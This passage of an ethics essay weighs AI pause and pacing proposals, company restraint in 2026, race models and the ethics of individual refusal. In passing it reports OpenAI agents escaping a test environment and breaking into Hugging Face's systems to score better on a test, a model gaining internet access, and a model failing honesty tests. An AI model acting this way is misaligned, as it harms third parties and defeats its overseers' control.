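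Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems that summer. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the access an employee has, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed at once to giving evaluators this access, whatever its rivals did.

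| | Why hold back? | For how long? | Who acts? | If rivals go on? | Once it is safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Safety work and regulation lag behind | At least six months | All laboratories, or else governments | The pause must cover all key actors | Development resumes |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Loss of control, freedom and dignity; possible extinction | No date | Presumably governments | The ban would bind them | It may resume if the public also agrees |
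| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence would kill everyone | No date, perhaps decades | States, by treaty | States stop them, by force if necessary | It may resume |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Automated AI research may move too fast | Only if the need arises | The American government and the companies | A shared mechanism has to restrain them | Progress continues |
| Amodei | Safety work needs time to keep up | As long as the risk requires | Companies, then governments | Outside evaluators stay; most of the slowing needs agreement | Progress continues |
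| Non-power | People are free only if they leave some power unused | Permanently | Anyone who has the power | The refusal holds | The refusal holds |

### What they share with non-power

The people making these proposals all reject the fatalism behind Gabor's law. They name something that companies may soon be able to build and say that people can decide not to build it yet. Some of them work for those companies, which matters because an engineer who signs such a statement tells her colleagues that building the next model is a choice. Ellul would have recognised this as a small act of profanation.

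Not all pause proposals contradict Gabor's law that whatever can be done will be done, because the law has no deadline. It would still hold if companies built superintelligence in 2045 instead of 2030. A six-month pause is therefore compatible with the law, but a ban that might never end would contradict it. Every pause proposal does conflict with the more practical belief that people must build a thing as soon as they can.

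Governments often defend that belief by citing their rivals. In September 2026 the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He may have been right about China, but a Chinese official could say the same about the United States with equal confidence, and each country's refusal to pause would then confirm the other's prediction.

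The Statement on Superintelligence also shares some of Ellul's reasons, listing losses of freedom and dignity among its concerns, alongside extinction. Because it requires public support as well as safety, people could refuse a superintelligence even if every expert judged it safe. That refusal would be a limit in Illich's sense, one that a society sets for itself. Most other pause proposals leave no room for such a decision because they treat safety as the only question.

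Yudkowsky and Soares want the strictest restraint, but their reason is further from Ellul's. If they are right, people must stay below the threshold of superintelligence to survive, and doing so would be ordinary prudence, like not drinking poison. A person can reject superintelligence both because it would kill her and because she thinks nobody should have it. If someone found a way to make it safe, she would learn which reason mattered more to her.

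### Control first, progress later

Most advocates of a pause want it because it would give researchers time to work on safety. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety work is slow, and that without enough time for it at each stage, people will build the next generation of AI before they know how to control it. Amodei uses similar reasoning to explain why he thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. The models of that time were so weak, he says, that using them to study dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to study human psychology. Today's models can teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two would now be worth having.

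Non-power does not have to be justified by what people do with the time gained by holding back. Ellul would not have asked about their plans for that time, just as he would not have asked about their plans for the sabbath. His ethic therefore does not have to show results, but it also offers little guidance to a researcher deciding whether the next six months would be better spent on testing or on training.

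Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not adding a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Mowshowitz adds that most of the employees who signed the July statement want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents do.

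The plan also leaves power with those who already hold it. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would let companies do the necessary work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it cannot overtake the United States. He thinks an authoritarian government would misuse a lead, and he may well be right. But someone who slows down only on condition that she stays ahead keeps her position. Ellul described non-power with Paul's advice to consider others greater than oneself, which cannot be read to include export controls.

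Some conditions could still lead to a permanent refusal. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from the research group AI Impacts, counts halting a category of work until people can be confident of its safety as one kind of slowdown, and notes that this might permanently rule out systems that are inherently unsafe. Such a ban would look the same as non-power from outside, but the people obeying it would still be waiting for assurance of safety.

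OpenAI has come close to accepting a condition of this sort. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason, quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, is that something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned, meaning that it has exactly the aims its makers intended. A limit set for that reason would still apply to a system that passed a safety test. The company also wrote that it would prefer not to build superintelligence at all if people could have it only by surrendering control of the future, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

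Yet the same essay calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and it lets the limits rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because a limit that may be raised later still binds until then. But how strongly it binds depends on who can raise it and on what evidence, and OpenAI has so far offered only a starting point for shared standards. Ellul wanted people to stop revering technique. Altman at least ranks it below people, writing that he loves technological acceleration but loves people more.

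The answer to the question about rivals is harder to find. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Bill Joy made nearly the same promise about his own software work in 2000. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters. If Amodei said yes, only the behaviour of rivals would keep him from supporting a pause. Mowshowitz suspects he would say no, which would mean that his opposition does not depend on the argument about China.

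Ellul complained that people who want to control technique never specify who will do it, and events in 2026 partly support him. In July the employees asked the federal government for help. In September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate, in a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website that called this likely the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Amodei said some forms of coordination were legally difficult and needed government support. The Treasury Secretary said the government could not pause because of China. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's plan and that Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

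But "no one" is too strong an answer to Ellul's question, because people have taken some modest steps. By November Anthropic was working with outside evaluators, and Amodei had welcomed an American hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### What the companies have done

Amodei and Altman both run companies that could train stronger models and sometimes choose not to, so their actions are better evidence of their restraint than their essays are.

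Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The original promise was a form of conditional restraint, because the pause would have ended once the safeguards were ready. Until then, however, it committed Anthropic to unilateral refusal, which means holding back whatever others do. The new policy removed that commitment, so Anthropic's willingness to pause now depends on its competitive position.

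A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and careless ones do not, the careless ones will build the dangerous system, and the careful one will have lost its influence over how they do it. Whether this is true depends on how easily others can replace a company that refuses. Ellul would object that any company can always make this argument by describing its rivals as less careful, and that a promise to hold back that lapses when a rival comes close will lapse just when keeping it would require a sacrifice.

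In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause or slow the development of new models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that at the end of November the company held back alone, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that no accident had prompted the delay. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days.

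In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) could hardly believe how short the proposed waits between models were. He had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50 when the driver ought to stop. He now thought Amodei's proposal was closer to slowing to 85. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that the dangerous point is six model generations away. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 360 and 540. Even these totals overstate the gain, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

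In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blogger raises a different problem. He writes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, nobody will see the training start, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. He does think something was delayed, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But he adds that Anthropic kept releasing products during the autumn. An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back more. He cites a post in which Amodei said that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

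OpenAI's restraint came after accidents. In July its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September one of its research models gained limited access to the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it resumed on 1 October, after cutting such training off from the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the September incident to the 2nd, but earlier reports dated it to the 20th, so this pause lasted at most about four weeks and may have lasted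 less than two.

Ellul compared technical society to a car that stops only by hitting a wall, and these pauses fit the comparison rather well, since they came after something had gone wrong. Pausing at that point was still better than continuing, and the pauses were voluntary. OpenAI says that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a more interesting case because OpenAI held the model back before the public could use it. The company cancelled the October release after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI gives this as an example of pacing and says that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. So the decision looks like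 a delay while the company repairs the model. If OpenAI never releases GPT-6.1 Astra but sells a repaired successor instead, it will have given up only this version of the model.

The companies' restraint still protects people whom a faulty model would have harmed, whether its makers acted from love or from prudence. But in each case the company held back so that it could continue its work, and said so. To practice non-power, an AI company would have to leave a model unbuilt or unsold because it thought people should not have that much power, even though the model had passed every test and customers wanted it.

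### What delay costs

At the start of his September essay, Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Preventable deaths like this are the most serious objection to any delay, including the one he proposes. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, every year of a pause will include deaths that AI would have prevented.

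About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would prevent one death in ten, delaying it by a year would lead to about 6 million more deaths. But an AI catastrophe might kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive. By this rough calculation, a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about one in 1,300, or 0.075 percentage points. The estimated harm from delay would be much greater if AI could make people live for centuries, and the estimated harm from extinction would be greater still if it included the loss of future generations.

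The calculation depends on whether delay makes people safer. If researchers use the year well, as Amodei expects, a reduction in risk of one in 1,300 seems easy to achieve. If they waste it, or if a careless rival uses it to catch up, 6 million people die with no gain in safety. Advocates of a pause should therefore explain how researchers would use the time.

They can also give up less by choosing carefully what to stop. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general, and hospitals could still use software that finds tumours under the Statement on Superintelligence. Scientists could keep improving systems that predict the shapes of proteins without building one that outperforms humans at every cognitive task. This is only a partial answer, because the most general systems may also turn out to be the best at medicine.

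Ellul would not have weighed lives in this way, but he could not consistently ignore the objection, because he thought people should use powers that serve life, and a cure for cancer plainly does. As in the radiologist's case, a refuser has no right to give up benefits that belong to someone else. The objection is stronger against permanent refusal of superintelligence than against a pause, because if some cures depended on it, patients in every later generation would go without them.

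Jonas offers a partial reply. He thought that people may stake everything to prevent the end of humanity, but not to improve human life, and individual deaths, however sad, do not threaten the species. He also doubted that abolishing death would be good, since a world without deaths would have little room for births. This counts against the wilder hopes for AI, but it does not comfort the parents of a sick child, and a person who refuses AI in the name of love should be able to explain herself to them. She could say that the system that might find the cure might also escape everyone's control, and that nobody yet knows how to get the cure without that risk. This is a good answer while it remains true, but if researchers solved the problem of control, she would in honesty have to reconsider, at least for medicine. On that point she would be closer to the advocates of a pause than Ellul's word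 "permanent" suggests.

### Restraint enforced by states

A pause that binds everyone needs somebody to enforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban research into more efficient ways of training AI. If a country outside the treaty built a large data centre and ignored every warning, they want the signatories to be ready to destroy the data centre, even if that country had nuclear weapons.

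Ellul distrusted nearly everything this plan relies on. He counted bureaucracy as a form of technique, and the plan requires a lot of it: registers of chips, inspectors, satellite pictures and laws about what scientists may publish. The bureaucracy would probably grow, because as programmers found ways to do more with fewer chips, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers. This is another case of self-augmentation, because each control makes the next one necessary. Officials who enforced the ban would also need to understand the forbidden systems, which might tempt their governments to keep a few.

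Supporters of a treaty can reply that it would burden very few people, and that most citizens would never meet an inspector. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and the largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. Governments already monitor uranium in a similar way, and few people feel less free because of it. The eight-chip rule would reach further, but a treaty could start with the largest data centres.

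Supporters of a treaty can add that a government that wins a race to superintelligence would have more power over its own citizens than any inspector, and that a treaty would require it to give up that prospect. This seems to me the better of the two arguments, and Ellul's principles support it, because he thought the growth of power was dangerous in itself. But it works only for a treaty that binds the strongest states first. If the United States and China kept their own systems and policed everyone else's, they would be using restraint to secure their power.

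### Whether Ellul's ethic allows support for a treaty

The argument that a treaty limiting AI can be a form of non-power begins with Ellul's view that institutions should practise non-power as well as individuals. A state that could build superintelligence, but signs away the right because it thinks nobody should have it, has done what he asked. Ellul also took part in public affairs himself. When he and Charbonneau resisted the development of the Aquitaine coast, they wanted a decision that would bind builders who did not share their beliefs. People who campaign for a treaty are asking governments to hold back. They gain no power over anyone by doing so, and they may protect many people who have no say in what AI companies do.

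The case against counting a treaty as non-power starts from Ellul's low opinion of politics, including treaties and international commissions. A treaty's supporters choose it because they expect it to work, and will drop it for something that works better, so they accept the standard of efficiency. Governments would restrain themselves mostly on the condition that other governments did the same. Inspections would end once scientists had declared superintelligence safe. Some treaties also rest on a threat of force, and attacking targets listed in advance would not be the accidental violence that Ellul allowed for.

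These arguments show that a treaty would not usually be an act of non-power, but not that someone who practises non-power must oppose one. A man who drives slowly for his own reasons can still vote for a speed limit, knowing that most drivers will obey it only for fear of a fine. He should not mistake their obedience for a free choice like his, or think that his vote excuses him from slowing down when the police are elsewhere. Similarly, an engineer who supports a treaty but keeps training larger models until governments sign it is asking others for restraint she does not practise.

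A follower of Ellul, however, could not defend the threat of bombing as non-power, and she would have good reason to support only a treaty that relied on inspection, trade and the signatories' own restraint. She would then have to accept that a determined government might build the forbidden system anyway. Niebuhr would have told her that she had no right to accept that risk on her neighbours' behalf, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, everyone would bear it.

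## What changes when one worker, user or company refuses

Until governments agree on a treaty, people who want to restrain AI have to refuse alone or in small groups. The best argument for letting Anthropic drop its promise to pause was that less careful companies would carry on without it. An engineer or a customer can make much the same argument against refusing. Whether the argument is right depends largely on replaceability, the extent to which someone else will do what a refuser declines to do.

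### A researcher who resigns

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI laboratory employs 1,000 researchers, each of whom adds 10 units of progress a year. One of them resigns because she thinks nobody should build what the laboratory is building. Her post stays empty for three months, so the laboratory loses 2.5 units. Her successor adds 9 units a year instead of 10, so it loses another 0.75 over the remaining nine months. In total, it loses 3.25 units out of 10,000 in the first year, or about 0.03 per cent, and 1 unit a year after that. If the laboratory advances at a steady rate, her resignation delays it by just under three hours in the first year and by less than an hour in each later year.

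Even if the laboratory never replaced her, it would lose only 10 units a year, or about nine hours' progress. Her departure would cause a longer delay if other people's work depended on hers. If 50 colleagues got only half as much done for three months because she alone understood a piece of software, the laboratory would lose a further 62.5 units, nearly twenty times the original loss of 3.25.

The successor may also be better at the job than the researcher who resigned. If the successor adds 11 units a year instead of her 10, the laboratory will make up for the vacancy before the end of the third year and will be ahead from then on because she left. A successor hired from a rival leaves a vacancy there, and the chain of vacancies ends only when an employer leaves a post unfilled or hires someone who was doing something else. If the researcher who resigned joins a rival, she only moves her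 10 units there. If she takes up safety research that nobody else would have done, that work may matter more than all the work she withheld.

A researcher who stays to make the laboratory safer should apply the same reasoning to her own influence. If one person in a thousand cannot slow the laboratory by leaving, she needs some reason to think she can change its course by staying. She may have one, for instance if she runs the team that decides whether a model is fit for release.

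In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) considers a scientist who justifies a job in chemical and biological weapons research with the old excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will." The scientist admits that his country would do better to have no such research. Glover points out that a hired killer or a police torturer could use the same excuse, since somebody is always willing to do the work. Yet he thinks it is hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as he mostly does himself.

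Glover replies that the scientist considering a job in weapons research has counted too few consequences. If he cares whether his research is useful, he could find something better to do with those years, whereas the other applicants probably don't choose their work that way. If he takes the job, colleagues who respect him will think better of weapons research. If he turns it down on moral grounds, he improves the moral climate of science a little, and he can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also imagines him taking the job and working as slowly as he can without being sacked, but he might then find it hard to keep the deceit out of the rest of his life.

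These side effects will not always be enough to justify refusing. Glover concedes that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might do more harm than good by refusing. He contrasts this scientist with Bertrand Russell, whose refusals mattered because the public noticed them. Similarly, a famous AI researcher may do much more by explaining her resignation to the newspapers than by vacating her job.

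Glover thinks that asking "What if everybody did the same?" fails to answer the weapons scientist, though many people would reply that way. He draws on the American philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question has to describe the act fully. "What if every scientist worked on chemical weapons?" omits the fact that someone equally qualified will take this job if the scientist refuses. With that fact included, the question becomes what would happen if scientists took such jobs whenever somebody else would have taken them anyway. The answer is that nothing would change, as the scientist had already argued.

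Some philosophers say that people must not take into account what others will do when deciding how to act. Glover objects that this can lead to disaster. For example, a state might reason that everyone should disarm, disarm alone, and be destroyed. He does not doubt that this would be noble, but says that anyone who acts this way has stopped judging by consequences. A person who practises non-power could accept that description of herself, though she would owe the other citizens an explanation.

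### A subscriber who cancels

A user's refusal can have an expected effect even though the company may not react to it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a firm selling an AI assistant rents fewer chips only after every 10,000 cancellations, and then cuts the number that 10,000 users need. A user who cancels will almost certainly change nothing, but she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a cut 10,000 times as large as her own use. The expected effect is therefore one user's worth of chips, the same as if the firm had responded to her alone.

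In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A shopper who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, which would cause 25 more chickens to suffer on a factory farm, so the expected effect of her purchase is one chicken's suffering. She does not need to know the crate's size, because an order twice as large is half as likely to be triggered by her purchase.

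Kagan then corrects this simple picture. Whether a shopper makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on whether she is twenty-fifth in the queue, because if she walked away, the next person would take her place. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders two more crates, and would do so without any one of them. If exactly 50 people do, the butcher would have ordered only one crate had any one of them stayed at home. Similarly, every subscriber who leaves the AI firm makes a difference if exactly 30,000 leave, but none does if 34,500 leave.

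The argument therefore depends on the shopper not knowing how many others will buy. Kagan admits that a shopper who knew that 66 other people would buy chicken that day could buy one without doing any harm, apart from the example she set. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people often know enough to be in nearly that position. The figure of 10,000 comes from Alastair Norcross, who made the same argument as Kagan and guessed that the chicken industry would respond each time 10,000 people gave up chicken. Budolfson replies that one person's chance of triggering the response may be far smaller than 1 in 10,000.

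In Budolfson's example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest in his stove. If Richard sold more than 18,000, he would raise the next month's print run by 5,000, to 25,000. But a customer who knows his sales record would be foolish to think she had a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing that increase. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar slack, so each link can absorb a small change in demand before it reaches the producer. Supermarkets throw meat away or sell it for dog food, and ranchers with limited land raise about as many cattle as it will hold.

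An AI firm might also have slack. If it usually has 3,000 cancellations a month and keeps enough spare chips to ignore any total below 10,000, a subscriber's chance of bringing the total to exactly 10,000 might be 1 in 10 million. Her expected effect would then be a thousandth of one user's worth.

In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) agree with Budolfson that Kagan's formula is not true in general, but they think he is wrong about chickens. They start from economists' estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. The figure is below a million because the extra demand raises the price and other people buy less. If each of those million purchases had almost no expected effect, the total could not come to 760,000.

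A defender of Budolfson could say that the effect is concentrated in a few purchases near a threshold, and that an ordinary shopper is far from one. Isaacs and colleagues reply that she cannot know this. Americans eat more than nine billion chickens a year, and nobody can predict the total to within a million. Since she might be any distance from a threshold, her expected effect is close to the average. On cautious assumptions, they estimate it at more than 0.6 of a chicken. Richard's customers are different because they know his sales so precisely.

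Waste does not necessarily weaken the effect of one purchase either. Isaacs and colleagues compare a shop that orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell with one that always orders a thousand extra. The second shop throws more away, but its orders rise and fall with its sales just as much. If some changes in demand are lost between shops and farms, the loss must reduce the effect of a million purchases in the same proportion as the effect of one. Farmers do respond to a million purchases, so most of the change in demand must reach them.

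An AI subscriber is probably more like a chicken buyer than like one of Richard's customers, because she does not know how many others will leave. But the estimate for chickens does not apply directly to AI, because a company that trains its next model with investors' money may go ahead whatever this month's subscribers do. A user on a free plan may even save the company money by leaving. If she moves to a rival's chatbot, she may change only which company profits.

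Some harms build up gradually and have no threshold. To address these, Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The following week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. No bandit now does any villager noticeable harm, yet all 100 villagers go hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total. By this reasoning, a subscriber can regard her payments as a small share of whatever the company does with them.

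That share is much less clearly worth worrying about than in the case of chickens, where it comes to most of one animal's life. Suppose that 100 million people use a company's systems, and that if they all left, its next model would arrive a year later. One user's share of the delay is about a third of a second. But if a year's delay would also reduce the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average. Her share would be 0.8 of a life, so even a tiny share of the delay can look important when the stake is this large. That figure would fall to zero or turn negative if the 100 million users took their money to a less careful company. A user cannot work out what her cancellation is worth until she knows what a mass cancellation would do, and people who agree about the arithmetic can still disagree completely about that.

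### A company that leaves the race

A company is large enough for its refusal to have visible effects, but its rivals can react. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is also its chance of avoiding a disaster.

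In an invented example, two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the weaker team gives up nothing for safety, so it scores 0.5. The stronger team must score more than that to win, so it can give up just under 0.1 for safety. Its chance of causing a disaster is then slightly over 90 per cent, even though it is the better team and would prefer to be careful.

How much safety the leader can choose also depends on enmity, which measures how much each team would mind another's success. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. At 0.5, it thinks a rival's success is half as good as its own. If each team knows the other's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.2. The rival could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, but winning at that level of risk would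 be no better for it than letting the leader finish.

Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. The chance of disaster averages 67 per cent with two teams, 75 per cent with three and 83 per cent with five, if capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability. The one exception is that extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

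They also find, to their surprise, that information adds to the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut its precautions. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each balances the small gain in its chance of winning from cutting precautions against the extra risk it would run if it won. On the same assumptions about capability and enmity, each of n teams then chooses a safety level of 1/n, and the average chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

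The paper does not include a team that withdraws, but we can use its rules to work out what would happen if one did. Suppose a third team with a capability of 0.45 joins the first two, enmity is 1, and everyone knows these figures.

| Who withdraws? | Lead of the best remaining team | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.10 | 90% |
| The team at 0.60 | 0.05 | 95% |
| The team at 0.50 | 0.15 | 85% |
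| The team at 0.45 | 0.10 | 90% |

So a withdrawal can make the race safer or more dangerous, or change nothing. The leader's departure does harm here because the two teams behind it are close together. If the third team had been at 0.2, the leader's departure would have left a lead of 0.3 and cut the chance of disaster to 70 per cent. A withdrawal helps on average across all possible sets of capabilities, since two teams are safer than three. A real company has to ask who would be first and second after it left, and how far apart they would be.

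A company considering withdrawal should also ask why its rivals cut corners. If the leader withdraws in the earlier example of two teams at 0.6 and 0.5, the result depends on why the other team was neglecting safety. If it was doing so only because of competitive pressure, it can now take every precaution, and the danger disappears. If it did not care about safety, it will now win and disaster is certain, whereas the leader would have kept the risk at about 90 per cent by staying in the race. The argument that a careful company must keep going is therefore much stronger when its rival is reckless than when its rival is only responding to pressure, but it may be hard to tell from outside which is true.

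A leader that pauses and then resumes could make things worse. In the model, it would return with a smaller lead and so have less room to slow down for safety. This result does not settle whether the companies' pauses in 2026 were wise, because the model assumes that a developer can gain safety only by slowing down at the finish, and the companies used some of their pauses to improve security.

A company that leaves the race should be careful about what it reveals, because an account of how far it had got may show its rivals how close the race is or how to catch up. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can prevent the trust that teams need to agree on anything, and they would rather reduce enmity by sharing goals or merging projects. The model also ignores what happens to the company's people and equipment. If its best researchers all join the same competitor, most of its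 capability stays in the race.

### Competition without a finish

In the racing model, competition ends when somebody wins. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe slower competition that could push refusers aside one at a time. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, without any sudden leap in AI or any openly hostile system. Companies and governments look after people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, that need weakens and people have less to bargain with.

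Competition makes each step of automation hard to refuse. Suppose two translation agencies both charge £50 a page. One replaces most of its translators with AI and cuts its price to £10. The owner of the other keeps her translators because she thinks the work should belong to people. Within three years she has lost four-fifths of her customers and had to dismiss four-fifths of her staff, so people do far less of the work even though her view hasn't changed. Governments face a similar problem if a rival can run its army or its tax office faster and more cheaply without people.

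Profanation would do little to stop this, because the agency's customers can want a cheaper translation without revering AI. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that prevention will require international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new research, which is much more than any single agency can supply.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. There is some reason to doubt this, because people who lose their wages buy less, and they can also strike, riot or elect a government that bans the systems that replaced them. Such upheaval might stop the process before people lost the power to stop it, but it would be miserable to live through.

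Some refusals are also much easier to sustain under competition than others. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, but the public still watches people play. A court may insist on a human translator who can answer for her work. The owner of the second agency might keep a fifth of her business indefinitely by serving customers who want a human translator. She would not have stopped the change, but she would have preserved a skill that people might want later and shown that an agency can survive without following the other one.

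### Reasons that do not depend on effects

Someone who would refuse even if refusing had no effect by any of these calculations still needs a reason to refuse, and an unbeliever needs one that does not come from the Gospels.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams invented the best-known case of a person in her position. In *Against Utilitarianism*, he describes George, who has just earned a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague can get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but the colleague argues that the laboratory will exist whatever George does, and that the job will otherwise go to a man with no scruples who would pursue the research more eagerly. That man corresponds to the successor who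 adds 11 units a year. A utilitarian, who wants whatever produces the most happiness overall, would say that George should obviously take the job.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams objected to how utilitarians decide whether George should take the job, but did not claim that taking it would be wrong. For utilitarians, it makes no difference in itself whether a weapon comes from George's own work or from work he left to someone else. Williams thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. George's opposition to such weapons is part of what his life is about, and utilitarians expect him to set it aside whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best consequences. Williams called this "an attack on his integrity", using the word in its old sense of wholeness.

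According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams thought that a person who treats his deepest commitments as factors to weigh in a calculation has already given them up. George therefore could not weigh integrity, in this sense, against his salary. Ellul's complaint about non-violent movements is very similar.

Williams gives an engineer reason to think that another person's willingness to build a system does not oblige her to build it first, but he does not prove that she ought to refuse. In his example, George's refusal would also affect his children, who are already suffering and did not choose his convictions. Ellul would have been uneasy with a reason that begins from a person's own projects, because he thought that people mostly need freeing from themselves. In his account, a person who refuses answers to God or to her neighbour when she asks what she may do, and her own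 wholeness is secondary.

According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, Glover discusses Williams's argument under the heading "The Solzhenitsyn principle". In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that an ordinary brave person can refuse to take part in lies, so that even if lies come to rule the world, they do so without his help. This is close to a definition of unilateral refusal. Glover looks at what such people achieve and finds that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less" and where people treat the powerful with less reverence. Someone who refused in order to create that climate would again be acting for an effect, but someone who refused for Solzhenitsyn's reason might still help to create it.

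Fairness can also be a reason to refuse. Glover says that a man who stops pushing a broken-down car makes the others push harder, whereas a person who fails to vote burdens nobody. But according to the Pomona College notes, unfairness may be wrong even if it makes no extra work for others. If a laboratory's staff agree not to work on a model and one of them secretly does, he treats his colleagues unfairly even if the company would have finished the model without him. Fairness of this kind gives people a reason to keep to a shared refusal, but not to start one.

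Christopher Kutz, an American legal philosopher, gives a reason to refuse that applies to someone acting alone. In *Complicity* (2000), he argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even when their own part makes no difference. He discusses the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when more than a thousand Allied aircraft set fire to the city and killed about 25,000 people. Kutz argues that each airman is linked to the deaths because he meant to do his share of the bombing, even though the city would have burned without him.

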